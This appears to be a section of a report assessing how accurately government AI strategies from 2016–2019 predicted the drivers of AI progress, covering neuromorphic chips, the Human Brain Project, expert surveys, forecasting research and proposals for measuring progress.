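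The clearest test on a chip designed for spiking networks is much smaller. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter model to Intel's chip. The model reads text in sequence, like an LSTM rather than a transformer, and most of its weights can take only three values (minus one, zero or one, times a constant), which replaces multiplication with addition. They ran one block of the model on a chip and estimated the whole model's performance from preliminary measurements.

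| Task | Loihi 2 | Small Nvidia GPU (Jetson), similar-sized transformer | Nvidia H100, same model as Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, tokens per second | 41.5 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| Writing, energy per token | 405 millijoules | 723 millijoules | 10,100 millijoules |
| Reading a 16,000-token text, tokens per second | 6,632 | 1,440 | 84,600 |
| Reading a 16,000-token text, energy per token | 3.7 millijoules | 11.5 millijoules | 0.9 millijoules |

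The figures for writing, which come from 500-token sequences, strongly favour Loihi 2, but the H100 was serving a single user, which leaves most of the chip idle. When reading a long text, the H100 can process many tokens together, as it does in training, and it was then 13 times faster than Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy. The model was also weak, averaging 39.6 per cent on six language tests where random guessing would score about 33. Qwen2, a 500-million-parameter transformer, scored 51.1.

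Later work has lowered the estimated energy use. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a version in which many units stay inactive, and estimates that this makes text generation 5.4 times faster and more energy-efficient on Loihi 2. The figure comes from applying a formula to earlier measurements, not from running the new model on the chip.

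Most other claims about spiking language models rely on simulation. For a model with 125 million parameters, *BiSpikCLM* (2026) reports energy use of 9.43 millijoules per sample, compared with 126.01 for a conventional equivalent. The calculation multiplies the number of arithmetic operations by the energy each should take. It leaves out the energy used to move data, which is usually much larger. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) says that such theoretical estimates are mainly useful for qualitative comparisons. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) acknowledges "a clear language-modeling gap" and the lack of measurements on physical neuromorphic hardware.

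### What the Human Brain Project delivered

The Human Brain Project's founder, Henry Markram, said it would simulate a human brain at the level of individual cells within a decade. It did not come close, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, which also describes years of conflict over management and goals. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter in 2014, and the board replaced the project's three-person leadership the following year. The European Union had promised €1 billion, but the project received €607 million. Scientific American attributes €406 million of this to the EU, while the European Commission's expert evaluators describe all of it as EU funding.

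*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) praised much of the project's neuroscience, including its detailed brain atlases, a research platform with more than 10,000 users, and personalised brain models that surgeons were testing in a 356-patient epilepsy trial.

Pipa and colleagues' findings on computing were more mixed. The project supported two neuromorphic machines, SpiNNaker and the German-led BrainScaleS, which earlier programmes had designed. Its main contribution was software that let outside researchers use the machines as services, and it also helped develop a second generation of each. A company in Dresden now sells SpiNNaker2 technology and has pilot projects with BMW and the chipmaker Infineon. But Pipa and colleagues also report that the project's researchers did most of their early AI work on GPUs, because it was unclear whether neuromorphic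 machines could support mainstream AI.

The original proposal did not mention AI. Researchers added it later, and the evaluators found this part of the project "quite fragmented", with "a small direct impact" on the applications that the proposal had foreseen. The project was mainly about the brain, so it would be unfair to call the whole of it a failed AI programme. Still, ten years of well-funded brain research did not automatically produce better AI.

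### Did neuroscience improve the algorithms?

Neuroscience had a large influence on AI before the strategies appeared. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neuron on a simplified biological one. Studies of cat vision inspired a 1980 Japanese neural network that was a forerunner of modern image recognition. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of theories of how animals learn. In 2015, DeepMind trained a network to play Atari games by having it revisit stored experiences, which its researchers compared to how a resting brain replays recent events.

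Neuroscience's influence is much harder to find in the methods that produced the largest gains after 2016. Engineers developed attention in transformers to improve automatic translation, although it shares its name with a mental process. Developers discovered the benefits of large-scale pretraining by running bigger experiments, and training on answers that a computer can check requires no theory of the brain. All neural networks draw something from neuroscience, but those ideas were already available in 2017, when governments were betting that new discoveries about the brain would add to them.

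Some ideas have moved the other way, from conventional AI to brain-inspired computing. One of the Human Brain Project's best-known learning methods, e-prop, adapts the gradient-based training of ordinary networks so that a spiking network can learn as events unfold. Pipa and colleagues say much of the project's related work aims to make learning rules more biologically plausible. Such rules can help explain the brain, but they are not necessarily more effective.

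### Scoring the three bets

| Bet | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips will outperform GPUs (US) | Hit | TPUs and tensor cores far surpassed the GPUs of 2016 |
| Data-centre chip for neural networks by 2020 (China's action plan) | Partial hit | A Chinese chip met the speed target but missed the efficiency target |
| Neuromorphic chips as the example of hardware that will beat GPUs (US) | Miss for 2016–2026 | Developers have not trained any leading model on one |
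| Neuromorphic chips as one of several long-term alternatives (US supercomputing plan) | Undecided | The period runs to between 2026 and 2036 |
| Brain-inspired chips (China) | Undecided | Long-range research with a 2030 goal; no effect on leading models so far |
| Brain science as a cause of AI's recent acceleration (China) | Miss | Its main contributions came decades earlier |
| New algorithms from brain research (China) | Undecided | Also due by 2030, with little sign of success |

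The American forecast about specialised chips was correct but not especially bold, because Google had announced the TPU five months earlier. The distinction between GPUs and AI chips has blurred, since Nvidia's GPUs now get most of their speed in AI work from circuits designed for that work.

China's chip target was more demanding. Huawei released the Ascend 910 in 2019, a year ahead of the deadline, and it could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, twice the target. The chip drew 310 watts, so it delivered about 0.83 trillion operations a second per watt, just short of the industry ministry's target of one trillion. In 2020, American export restrictions cut Huawei off from the chip's Taiwanese manufacturer.

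### Could energy limits bring neuromorphic chips into use?

The best argument for giving neuromorphic chips more time is that developers may run short of electricity. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. If developers cannot get enough power, a chip that does the same work with less energy becomes valuable even if it is slower.

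A small advantage would not last long, because conventional chips are also improving. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, they would overtake a rival that is now twice as efficient in

log(2) ÷ log(1.4) ≈ 2 years

A tenfold advantage would last nearly seven years, which might be long enough to justify new software and factories. But nobody has yet measured an advantage that large on a competitive language model.

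Chip designers can also borrow the useful ideas without adopting spikes. Patel and Singh think the most promising near-term way to reduce data movement is to put some processing inside or beside conventional memory. Many large models already activate only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation much as a neuron does when it stays silent.

Neuromorphic chips have better prospects in small devices that respond to occasional events, such as a battery-powered camera that detects movement. These devices handle one signal at a time, do little work when nothing changes and don't need a very large model. Commercial success there would make AI cheaper to use in more places, but training a more capable general-purpose model on such chips would still require a training method that works well on them at large scale.

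## Which errors recur, and did experts make them too?

Officials made two errors in almost all the strategies. They listed the causes of AI progress without ranking them, and they expected AI to remain a collection of single-task tools. Leading researchers believed much the same in 2016, so these errors mostly came from experts. Governments added smaller mistakes of their own by seldom giving dates and by sometimes reporting divided expert opinion as a consensus.

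### Six suspected errors

A critic could accuse the strategies' writers of six errors. Each error has at least one clear example, and at least one document or speaker avoided it.

| Suspected error | Example | Counterexample | How common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing drivers without ranking them | The American "three factors" of 2016 | The Villani mission put data first | Very common |
| Grouping technologies because they share a budget, a bill or a rival country | Lamar Smith called quantum computing part of AI | Britain planned quantum research separately | Occasional |
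| Assuming AI would stay a set of single-task tools | The American "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI | Greg Brockman's testimony on the generality of neural networks | Very common |
| Favouring inputs that governments control | British data trusts | China's State Council admitted a weakness in high-end chips | Common in budgets, rare in explanations of progress |
| Giving no dates or probabilities | Smith's promised AI discoveries from quantum research | The American "very unlikely" within 20 years | Very common |
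| Underrating private investment | Smith's comparison of public budgets | The American forecast that companies would be the "main engine" | Mixed |

Analysts were still using the unranked list after the first strategies appeared. CNA (2020), an American defence research organisation, attributed the current wave of AI to cheap storage and plentiful data, faster learning algorithms and growing computing power, without ranking the three. An undated brief from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, made a bolder claim. It said there were no "new fundamental advancements" behind the recent interest in AI and credited faster computers with making existing methods practical. The brief was right about hardware, but it gave readers no reason to look out for an invention like the transformer.

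The grouping of technologies by budget is easiest to see in accounting. A classification of American defence spending by the analytics firm Govini (2020) puts quantum computing, neuromorphic engineering, supercomputing and virtual reality under "Artificial Intelligence", alongside deep learning. These headings may be useful for tracking contracts, but anyone who uses them to add up AI spending will count a quantum processor as an investment in AI. Smith had a quantum bill to promote, and most governments kept quantum computing and AI apart, so particular speakers and analysts made this error more than the strategies did.

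Governments favoured inputs they controlled, such as public data, in their recommendations, but generally not in their explanations of past progress. The American, Chinese, British and French lists of causes all included computing power and algorithms, which companies and universities mostly supplied, so owning public data does not seem to have convinced officials that it mattered most. Favouring data in the recommendations was partly reasonable, because a minister can publish weather records but can't order a better algorithm. It became a mistake when officials assumed that the inputs they could supply were also the ones in short supply.

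Smith's speech is also the best example of a politician overlooking companies. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Smith warned that by some accounts China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030, while the Pentagon's unclassified investment was only $600 million in 2016. But the Chinese figure covers about 12 years. Spread evenly, it comes to about $580 million a year, slightly less than the Pentagon's figure for 2016 alone. Smith also left out American companies. A study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Air Force cited an estimate of about $30 billion a year for corporate research and development in AI, roughly 25 times the federal government's unclassified spending in 2016.

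The National Science and Technology Council had avoided this mistake two years earlier, but even an official who accepted its forecast would have struggled to predict how much money would go into a single model. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, estimated that equity deals with AI startups were worth about $5 billion in 2016 and growing by around 50 per cent a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of computing for the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Over eight years the two rates give very different results:

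startup investment: 1.5⁸ ≈ 26

cost of the largest training runs: 2.4⁸ ≈ 1,100

Governments expected companies to spend more. They did not expect companies to concentrate so much of the money on a few very large models.

The single-task assumption may help to explain this, and also why governments that named computing power did so little about it. The cost of training a system for any fixed task was falling fast. Training one to label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). An official who thought of AI as a set of such tasks could reasonably conclude that computing would become affordable without government action. But making a general-purpose model larger improved it at many tasks at once, so developers spent what they saved, and a great deal more, on larger models.

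### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is the best record of expert opinion at the time. Its survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. They answered in May and June 2016, a few months before the first American reports. Respondents resembled non-respondents in seniority, citations and country, but their opinions about AI may still have differed.

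The survey asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Each researcher received a few of them and estimated either the years by which a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible, or the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50 per cent for six of the tasks.

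| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | A program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Not reached by then; the robots that folded clothes in 2024 were still slow |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | Reached in about 2021 |
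| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | Early 2026 | Reached in about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | An AI system solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 contest |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | Models now prove important new theorems, though people often choose the questions |

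The researchers were about right on poker and too optimistic about laundry. They were a few years too pessimistic about writing and programming, and about 25 years too pessimistic about the Putnam. General-purpose language models probably account for most of the milestones reached early, since the same kind of model learned to write essays, programs and proofs. The researchers had been asked about each task separately, as if a laboratory would have to choose to work on each one. Nothing in the survey would have led an official to expect one method to reach so many of the milestones together.

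The same survey also asked about the causes of progress, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the results. Researchers estimated how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade with only half as much of a given input. For computing, this meant that hardware costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold, which is about half the fall on a logarithmic scale.

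| Input cut by about half | Median estimate of progress lost |
|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of computing | 50 per cent |
| Progress in algorithms | 50 per cent |
| Work on training data | 40 per cent |
| Funding | 40 per cent |
| Researchers' effort | 30 per cent |

The researchers rated the inputs almost equally, and because only 59 to 71 people answered each question, the small differences mean little. Their answers add up to 210 per cent, which makes sense only if they thought the inputs depended on one another, as the American council did when it described three factors that built on each other. Officials who declined to rank the drivers therefore reported the field's view accurately.

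Researchers still held roughly that view seven years later. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked a much larger group a similar question (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Cheaper computing now came first, with algorithms and researchers' effort last, but the answers were still fairly even across the factors. Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. They also suspected that some people had misunderstood the question, because an unusual number answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

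### Two expert panels

A panel that meets and writes a report might do better than a survey, which collects quick individual judgements. Stanford University hosts the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes such a panel every few years. The first panel had 17 members, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) a month before the American government's reports.

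The panel stated the single-task assumption more firmly than most governments did. It found no sign of a "general purpose" AI and wrote that each application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". It divided its forecasts among eight areas of life, including transport, health care and education. The assumption was correct for the AI of 2016, but the panel was wrong to let it shape a forecast for 2030. The strategies that planned separate programmes for separate sectors made the same mistake. The panel also expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace "soon". By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities, but most Americans had never ridden in one.

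The American council shared the Stanford panel's conclusions and also used its work directly. In a footnote to its passage on the three factors, the council referred readers to the panel's appendix for a fuller history of AI.

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, reached similar conclusions in a 2017 report for the Pentagon, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. It recommended keeping investment in general AI "modest", because this was "not currently a rapidly advancing area", and giving significant support to tools that help people do their work. JASON also expected deep learning to become a building block in "more complicated, hybrid AI architectures" and thought it "not the only or final answer". The same expectation appears in the American research plan and in DARPA's idea of a third wave. This forecast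 was partly right. Modern systems do combine language models with search engines, calculators and proof checkers, but most of their capability still comes from a single neural network.

JASON did better than the civilian plans on hardware. It recommended that the Pentagon give researchers inside and outside the department access to "large-scale GPU training platforms" and labelled datasets. The recommendation came 17 months before Brockman told Congress that universities were running short of computing power. JASON recognised computing power as a practical bottleneck for researchers, though it did not expect what the computers would eventually produce.

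### A consensus that did not exist

The American council's error on human-level AI was partly its own, because it overstated how much experts agreed. It wrote that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", which it called the current consensus of private-sector experts, and that arrival within 20 years was "very unlikely". Experts in 2016 disagreed widely. The average forecast in Grace and colleagues' first survey gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45. That puts the chance within 20 years between those figures and well above 10 per cent, which few people would call "very unlikely".

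Expert opinion also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Asked directly for the chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 20 years, the median researcher said 10 per cent. Others first considered a series of occupations, then gave the chance that machines could do all of them within 20 years. Their median answer was 0.01 per cent, a thousand times lower for nearly the same event. AI Impacts reported this in December 2016, too late for the council to know about it, but the result suggests that experts had no settled opinion for officials to report.

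The council did cite an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which covered four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The council reported that half the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, only four years after the council's 20-year period ends in October 2036. It had reasons to discount the survey. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, an easier standard than the council's, and about two-thirds of their 170 respondents came from two conferences, one on general AI and one on the theory of AI. But the council's own footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to "centuries from now", so "experts disagree" would have been a more accurate summary than "consensus". It would also have given agencies a better reason to watch for surprises.

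Researchers were slow to change their minds too. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which they gave human-level AI an even chance moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, although the transformer and GPT-3 both appeared in that time. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The American officials who reissued their 2016 forecasts in 2019 were no slower to update than researchers. The researchers' revised forecasts were still too cautious. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, but models were proving important new theorems within three.

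### Company forecasts

Companies were more willing than governments to give dates, and they tended to make the opposite error, overestimating progress. Brockman's forecast of computing growth was far too high. In August 2016 Ford announced a car without a steering wheel or pedals for use in ride services by 2021, but the venture it had backed to develop the technology closed in 2022. The American council quoted the chief executives of Google and IBM to show how seriously industry took AI. Google's bet on machine learning succeeded. IBM had called Watson, its own AI effort, the biggest bet in its 105-year history, but it agreed to sell much of its Watson health business in 2022.

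Officials were inconsistent about forecasts from people with something to sell. At the 2018 hearing, Congressman Marc Veasey repeated a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI would create 2.3 million jobs by 2020. He did not mention that Gartner also expected AI to eliminate 1.8 million jobs, for a net gain of only half a million. Brockman's more useful warning about general AI met with polite scepticism.

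### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

The American council had good reason to be modest about long-range forecasts. Its remark that forecasts beyond ten years were "rarely better than coin-flips" came from a 2012 review by Carrie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American consultancy. Mullins also co-wrote *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), which tested how nine features of a forecast, such as its method and time horizon, affected its accuracy.

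Fye and colleagues examined forecasts that gave a date, and counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of that date. For example, a 2016 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2036 would succeed if the technology arrived between 2030 and 2042. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. A coin toss is a poor benchmark for these rates because guessing the right 12-year period is much harder than guessing yes or no.

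Government documents needed more interpretation than other sources, but their forecasts succeeded about as often, so officials are probably no worse at forecasting in general than everyone else. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when.

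Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. They collected 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts within their expertise from 0 (entirely wrong) to 1 (entirely right), and the average score was 0.76.

The gap between 14 per cent and 0.76 is partly due to differences in the tests. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, as a tested system, a product on sale or an experimental deployment in any advanced country. They counted a technology that arrived ten years early as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. The Army's scientists were also judging the kind of technology that the Army develops, and they did so two years before the 2020 deadline.

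A more serious weakness, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies the forecasters failed to mention. If a government in 2016 had named ten technologies and eight had arrived, it would score 0.8 by this method even if it had missed language models. For a government trying to avoid surprises, that omission could matter more than the eight successes.

Their most generous measure counts a forecast as correct if it pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still receiving investment. By this measure, 89 per cent of the forecasts were correct, but a funder can help a forecast succeed by continuing to pay for the research. The quantum and brain-inspired bets would both count as correct, although neither technology has improved the leading AI models.

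Both studies found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. In Kott and Perconti's data, forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar gap in forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of their forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

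This helps explain why almost every government's strategy named computing power and data, which were growing along visible trends, but none predicted the transformer or large-scale pretraining, which came from particular discoveries. Extrapolating from trends can also fail, as Brockman found after extending one for five years without allowing for its cost.

Forecasts of human-level AI have a particularly poor record. The American council cited a review of 95 such predictions by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. In an earlier analysis of the same predictions, Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and that experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs. A forecast of about 20 years is near enough to interest people but too distant to be checked soon. The council's own forecast also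 covered 20 years, but it predicted that human-level AI would not arrive in that time.

Many of these forecasts are also hard to score because the forecasters did not say exactly what they were predicting. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, notes that forecasts of human-level AI rarely define the level of ability they mean. It suggests more precise targets, such as machines that could replace median workers in 70 per cent of occupations after a year of training, at the same cost as a person. The vagueness in the strategies therefore also came partly from the experts.

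### Why officials wrote them this way

Some of the errors arise because strategies have purposes besides prediction. *Talking AI into Being*, a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compared the language of the Chinese, American, French and German strategies. It found that all four governments made nearly the same argument, presenting AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, stressing international competition, and offering national leadership as the answer. The futures they described differed a good deal, reflecting each country's politics and economy. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such documents help to create the future they describe, because governments back it with money and rules.

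Probabilities are hard to include in a story of this kind. A minister who calls AI inevitable will find it awkward to add that a particular technology has a 20 per cent chance of contributing to it. The story also encourages people to group technologies together, since a rival's spending on supercomputers, quantum research and AI can all serve as evidence of the same race.

In the 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described a cycle that suggests how hopes turn into plans. Researchers make promises to attract support, sponsors accept them, and the promises become requirements the researchers must try to meet. The Human Brain Project followed this path closely when its founders' hopes for brain-like computing became part of a ten-year programme. Van Lente's account does not imply that anyone is dishonest. Researchers who promise nothing may get no money, and sponsors who repeat the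 promises have to justify their budgets.

The American council's consultations show how such promises reach officials. The council held five public workshops and received 161 written responses. Business leaders, technologists and economists asked for more public money for AI research, and research agencies said the field could use a significant increase productively. The council recommended a steady increase. Most of the people who gave evidence stood to benefit from that advice, though it may well have been good.

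The lists are probably unranked because committees wrote them. The subcommittee that prepared the 2016 report represented 20 departments and agencies, including the Department of Energy, which owns supercomputers, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which holds medical data. Ranking the factors would have meant telling some of them that their contribution mattered less. Listing three interdependent factors without ranking them would have avoided that dispute. The researchers' survey suggests another explanation, that the factors were hard to separate, and both could be true.

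### Is it fair to call these errors?

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, and they were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Anyone who scores a 2016 strategy after using a language model is prone to the same bias.

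Comparing officials with experts of the same period is useful because the experts did not know the outcome either. Officials should get little blame for the single-task assumption in 2016, since the Stanford panel and JASON shared it. They deserve more blame for declaring a consensus, because their own footnotes contained contradictory evidence. For the 2019 American update, they deserve an intermediate amount of blame. Results from GPT-2 and OpenAI's study of computing growth were available to them, but most researchers had not changed their forecasts by then either.

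The choice of documents can also distort the result. Kott and Perconti considered a 1992 study prescient but left it out because it gave no date. A scorer who needs clear statements will favour confident writers and overlook cautious ones. The American and Chinese AI strategies contain the most checkable statements, so they account for most of the hits and misses. Canada's short strategy does well partly because it contains so few predictions. Many of the 18 strategies that Dutton counted by late 2018 have had far less attention from English-speaking researchers.

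Defenders of the strategies can argue that hedges and political signals should not be scored as forecasts. How a scorer treats hedges makes a large difference to the results. Kott and Perconti rewrote statements such as "it is possible that technology X would become available" as plain predictions that it would. Under the same treatment, China's statement that quantum computing "may trigger" a change in AI, which is still undecided, would look much more like a failed prediction. It is fairer to keep the hedge and give less credit if the technology succeeds.

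Political purpose is a weaker excuse for explicit claims about cause and effect. Smith's claim about quantum computing, for example, is true or false whatever the motive behind it. Some forecasting researchers suggest that accuracy is the wrong measure for long-range forecasts, because the agreement people reach while preparing a forecast may be worth more than the forecast itself. The American strategy brought agencies together, but agreement on a mistaken picture can also make it harder to change plans.

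Copying poses the greatest difficulty for anyone looking for recurring errors. Governments read one another's plans and consulted many of the same scientists. In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) informed American legislators of China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and two months later members of Congress were citing Chinese spending at the hearing. When several governments repeat an error from a common source, it is closer to one error than to several. Statisticians have a simple formula for this:

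effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of documents and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for perfect copying. With eight documents and a correlation of 0.8, the result is

8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

Even with a correlation of 0.5, the strategies would amount to only 1.8 independent judgements. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, but the near-identical diagnoses suggest that it was high. The number of governments that made the same mistake is therefore weak evidence of how well officials judged. It is more informative to look at where they departed from the common view, as when France asked for computers to rival those of private companies and Canada concentrated on two methods of machine learning.

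## How could governments predict enabling technologies better?

Officials lacked a way to notice errors in their AI strategies of 2016 to 2019. Consulting more experts would not have fixed the strategies, because leading researchers made the same two main errors. Officials could have measured AI progress regularly, scored forecasts for accuracy and attached conditions to research funding, and there is now some evidence on how well each of these works.

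### Measuring progress

If officials test the same abilities every few months and record how much compute and data each new model used, they can see which inputs grow as results improve. They can also see when an assumption stops being true, such as that each system does only one task. The National Science and Technology Council asked a subcommittee to do something like this in 2016. Greg Brockman repeated the request in Congress two years later, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He wanted policy to move towards "forecasts rather than intuition" and thought the government was well placed to "set some of the goalposts".

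Governments did little to measure AI progress for several years. A US federal progress report on AI research, published in November 2019, described the projects agencies were funding, not what AI systems could do. Organizations outside government did most of the measuring. Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, first appeared in 2017, and Epoch AI started tracking training compute in 2022. Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced models only in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT.

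The British body, now the AI Security Institute, tests leading models for skills such as hacking and help with laboratory biology, in some cases before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. The American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also compares American models with foreign ones; in 2016 the council had recommended watching other countries' AI. In September 2025 the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American rivals in performance, cost and security.

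Both institutes chose what to measure mainly for security reasons. A minister can learn from their results that models' hacking skills are improving quickly, but not whether the cause is more compute, better data or a new training method. To predict enabling technologies, governments also need a record of inputs. The European Union's AI Act provides part of this record by requiring developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States had a similar rule, with a threshold ten times higher, from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A regulator that also collected figures on post-training could fill the largest gap in today's evidence on what drives AI progress.

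The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit in Britain, is the closest thing to the milestone list that the council wanted. It covers compute, data and algorithms as well as AI's abilities. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody maintains a single, continuously updated account of what AI can do, and that reviews like theirs are snapshots.

Their February 2026 edition shows how quickly a snapshot can age. It describes a measure developed by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models: the length of software task, in terms of a skilled person's time, that a model completes in 80 per cent of attempts. The best models managed about 30 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every seven months. In May METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts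 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). At the old rate, that improvement should have taken

log₂(186 ÷ 30) × 7 months ≈ 18 months

It came three months after publication. The 30-minute figure was already a few months old by then, but an annual report is still too slow to track a trend like this.

Tests also become outdated. Leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A government that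 wants a long series of results therefore has to keep paying for new tests and keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

Company secrecy is a harder problem. The council warned in 2016 that competition might make progress difficult to monitor, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR had unusual access to the company and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help rivals move faster. Those details would be useful for predicting enabling technologies, because whatever would speed up a rival is probably a driver of progress.

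Voluntary publication can't solve this, but a government could require confidential reports from developers, as medicines regulators do, and publish industry totals. With so few leading companies, readers might learn a good deal about each one even from a total, so officials would have to publish less detail than outside researchers would like.

### Scored forecasts

If forecasts state a probability, a deadline and the evidence that will settle the question, forecasters can learn from their mistakes and officials can find out whose judgement to trust. The council suggested forecasting tournaments in 2016, just after IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, had finished the largest test of the idea. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on world events. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, called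 its best performers superforecasters. It reported beating a control group's average forecast by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy, as did working in teams and giving more weight to forecasts from people with good records.

Most of those questions concerned elections, conflicts or prices within the following year. IARPA also paid for SciCast, a prediction market for science and technology that the council cited. Participants could link questions, for instance by raising the probability of one discovery if another came first. The market was more accurate than a simple average of opinions, but IARPA's funding ended in 2015, before the council published its recommendation. The market ran for about two years, which was too short to test whether anyone was good at forecasting technology ten years ahead.

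A 2022 forecasting tournament provides better evidence on AI. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and subject experts. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
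|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| Score on MMLU, exams in many subjects | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible. Earlier forecasts about MATH and MMLU also underestimated progress. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results after one year reached levels forecasters had considered very unlikely.

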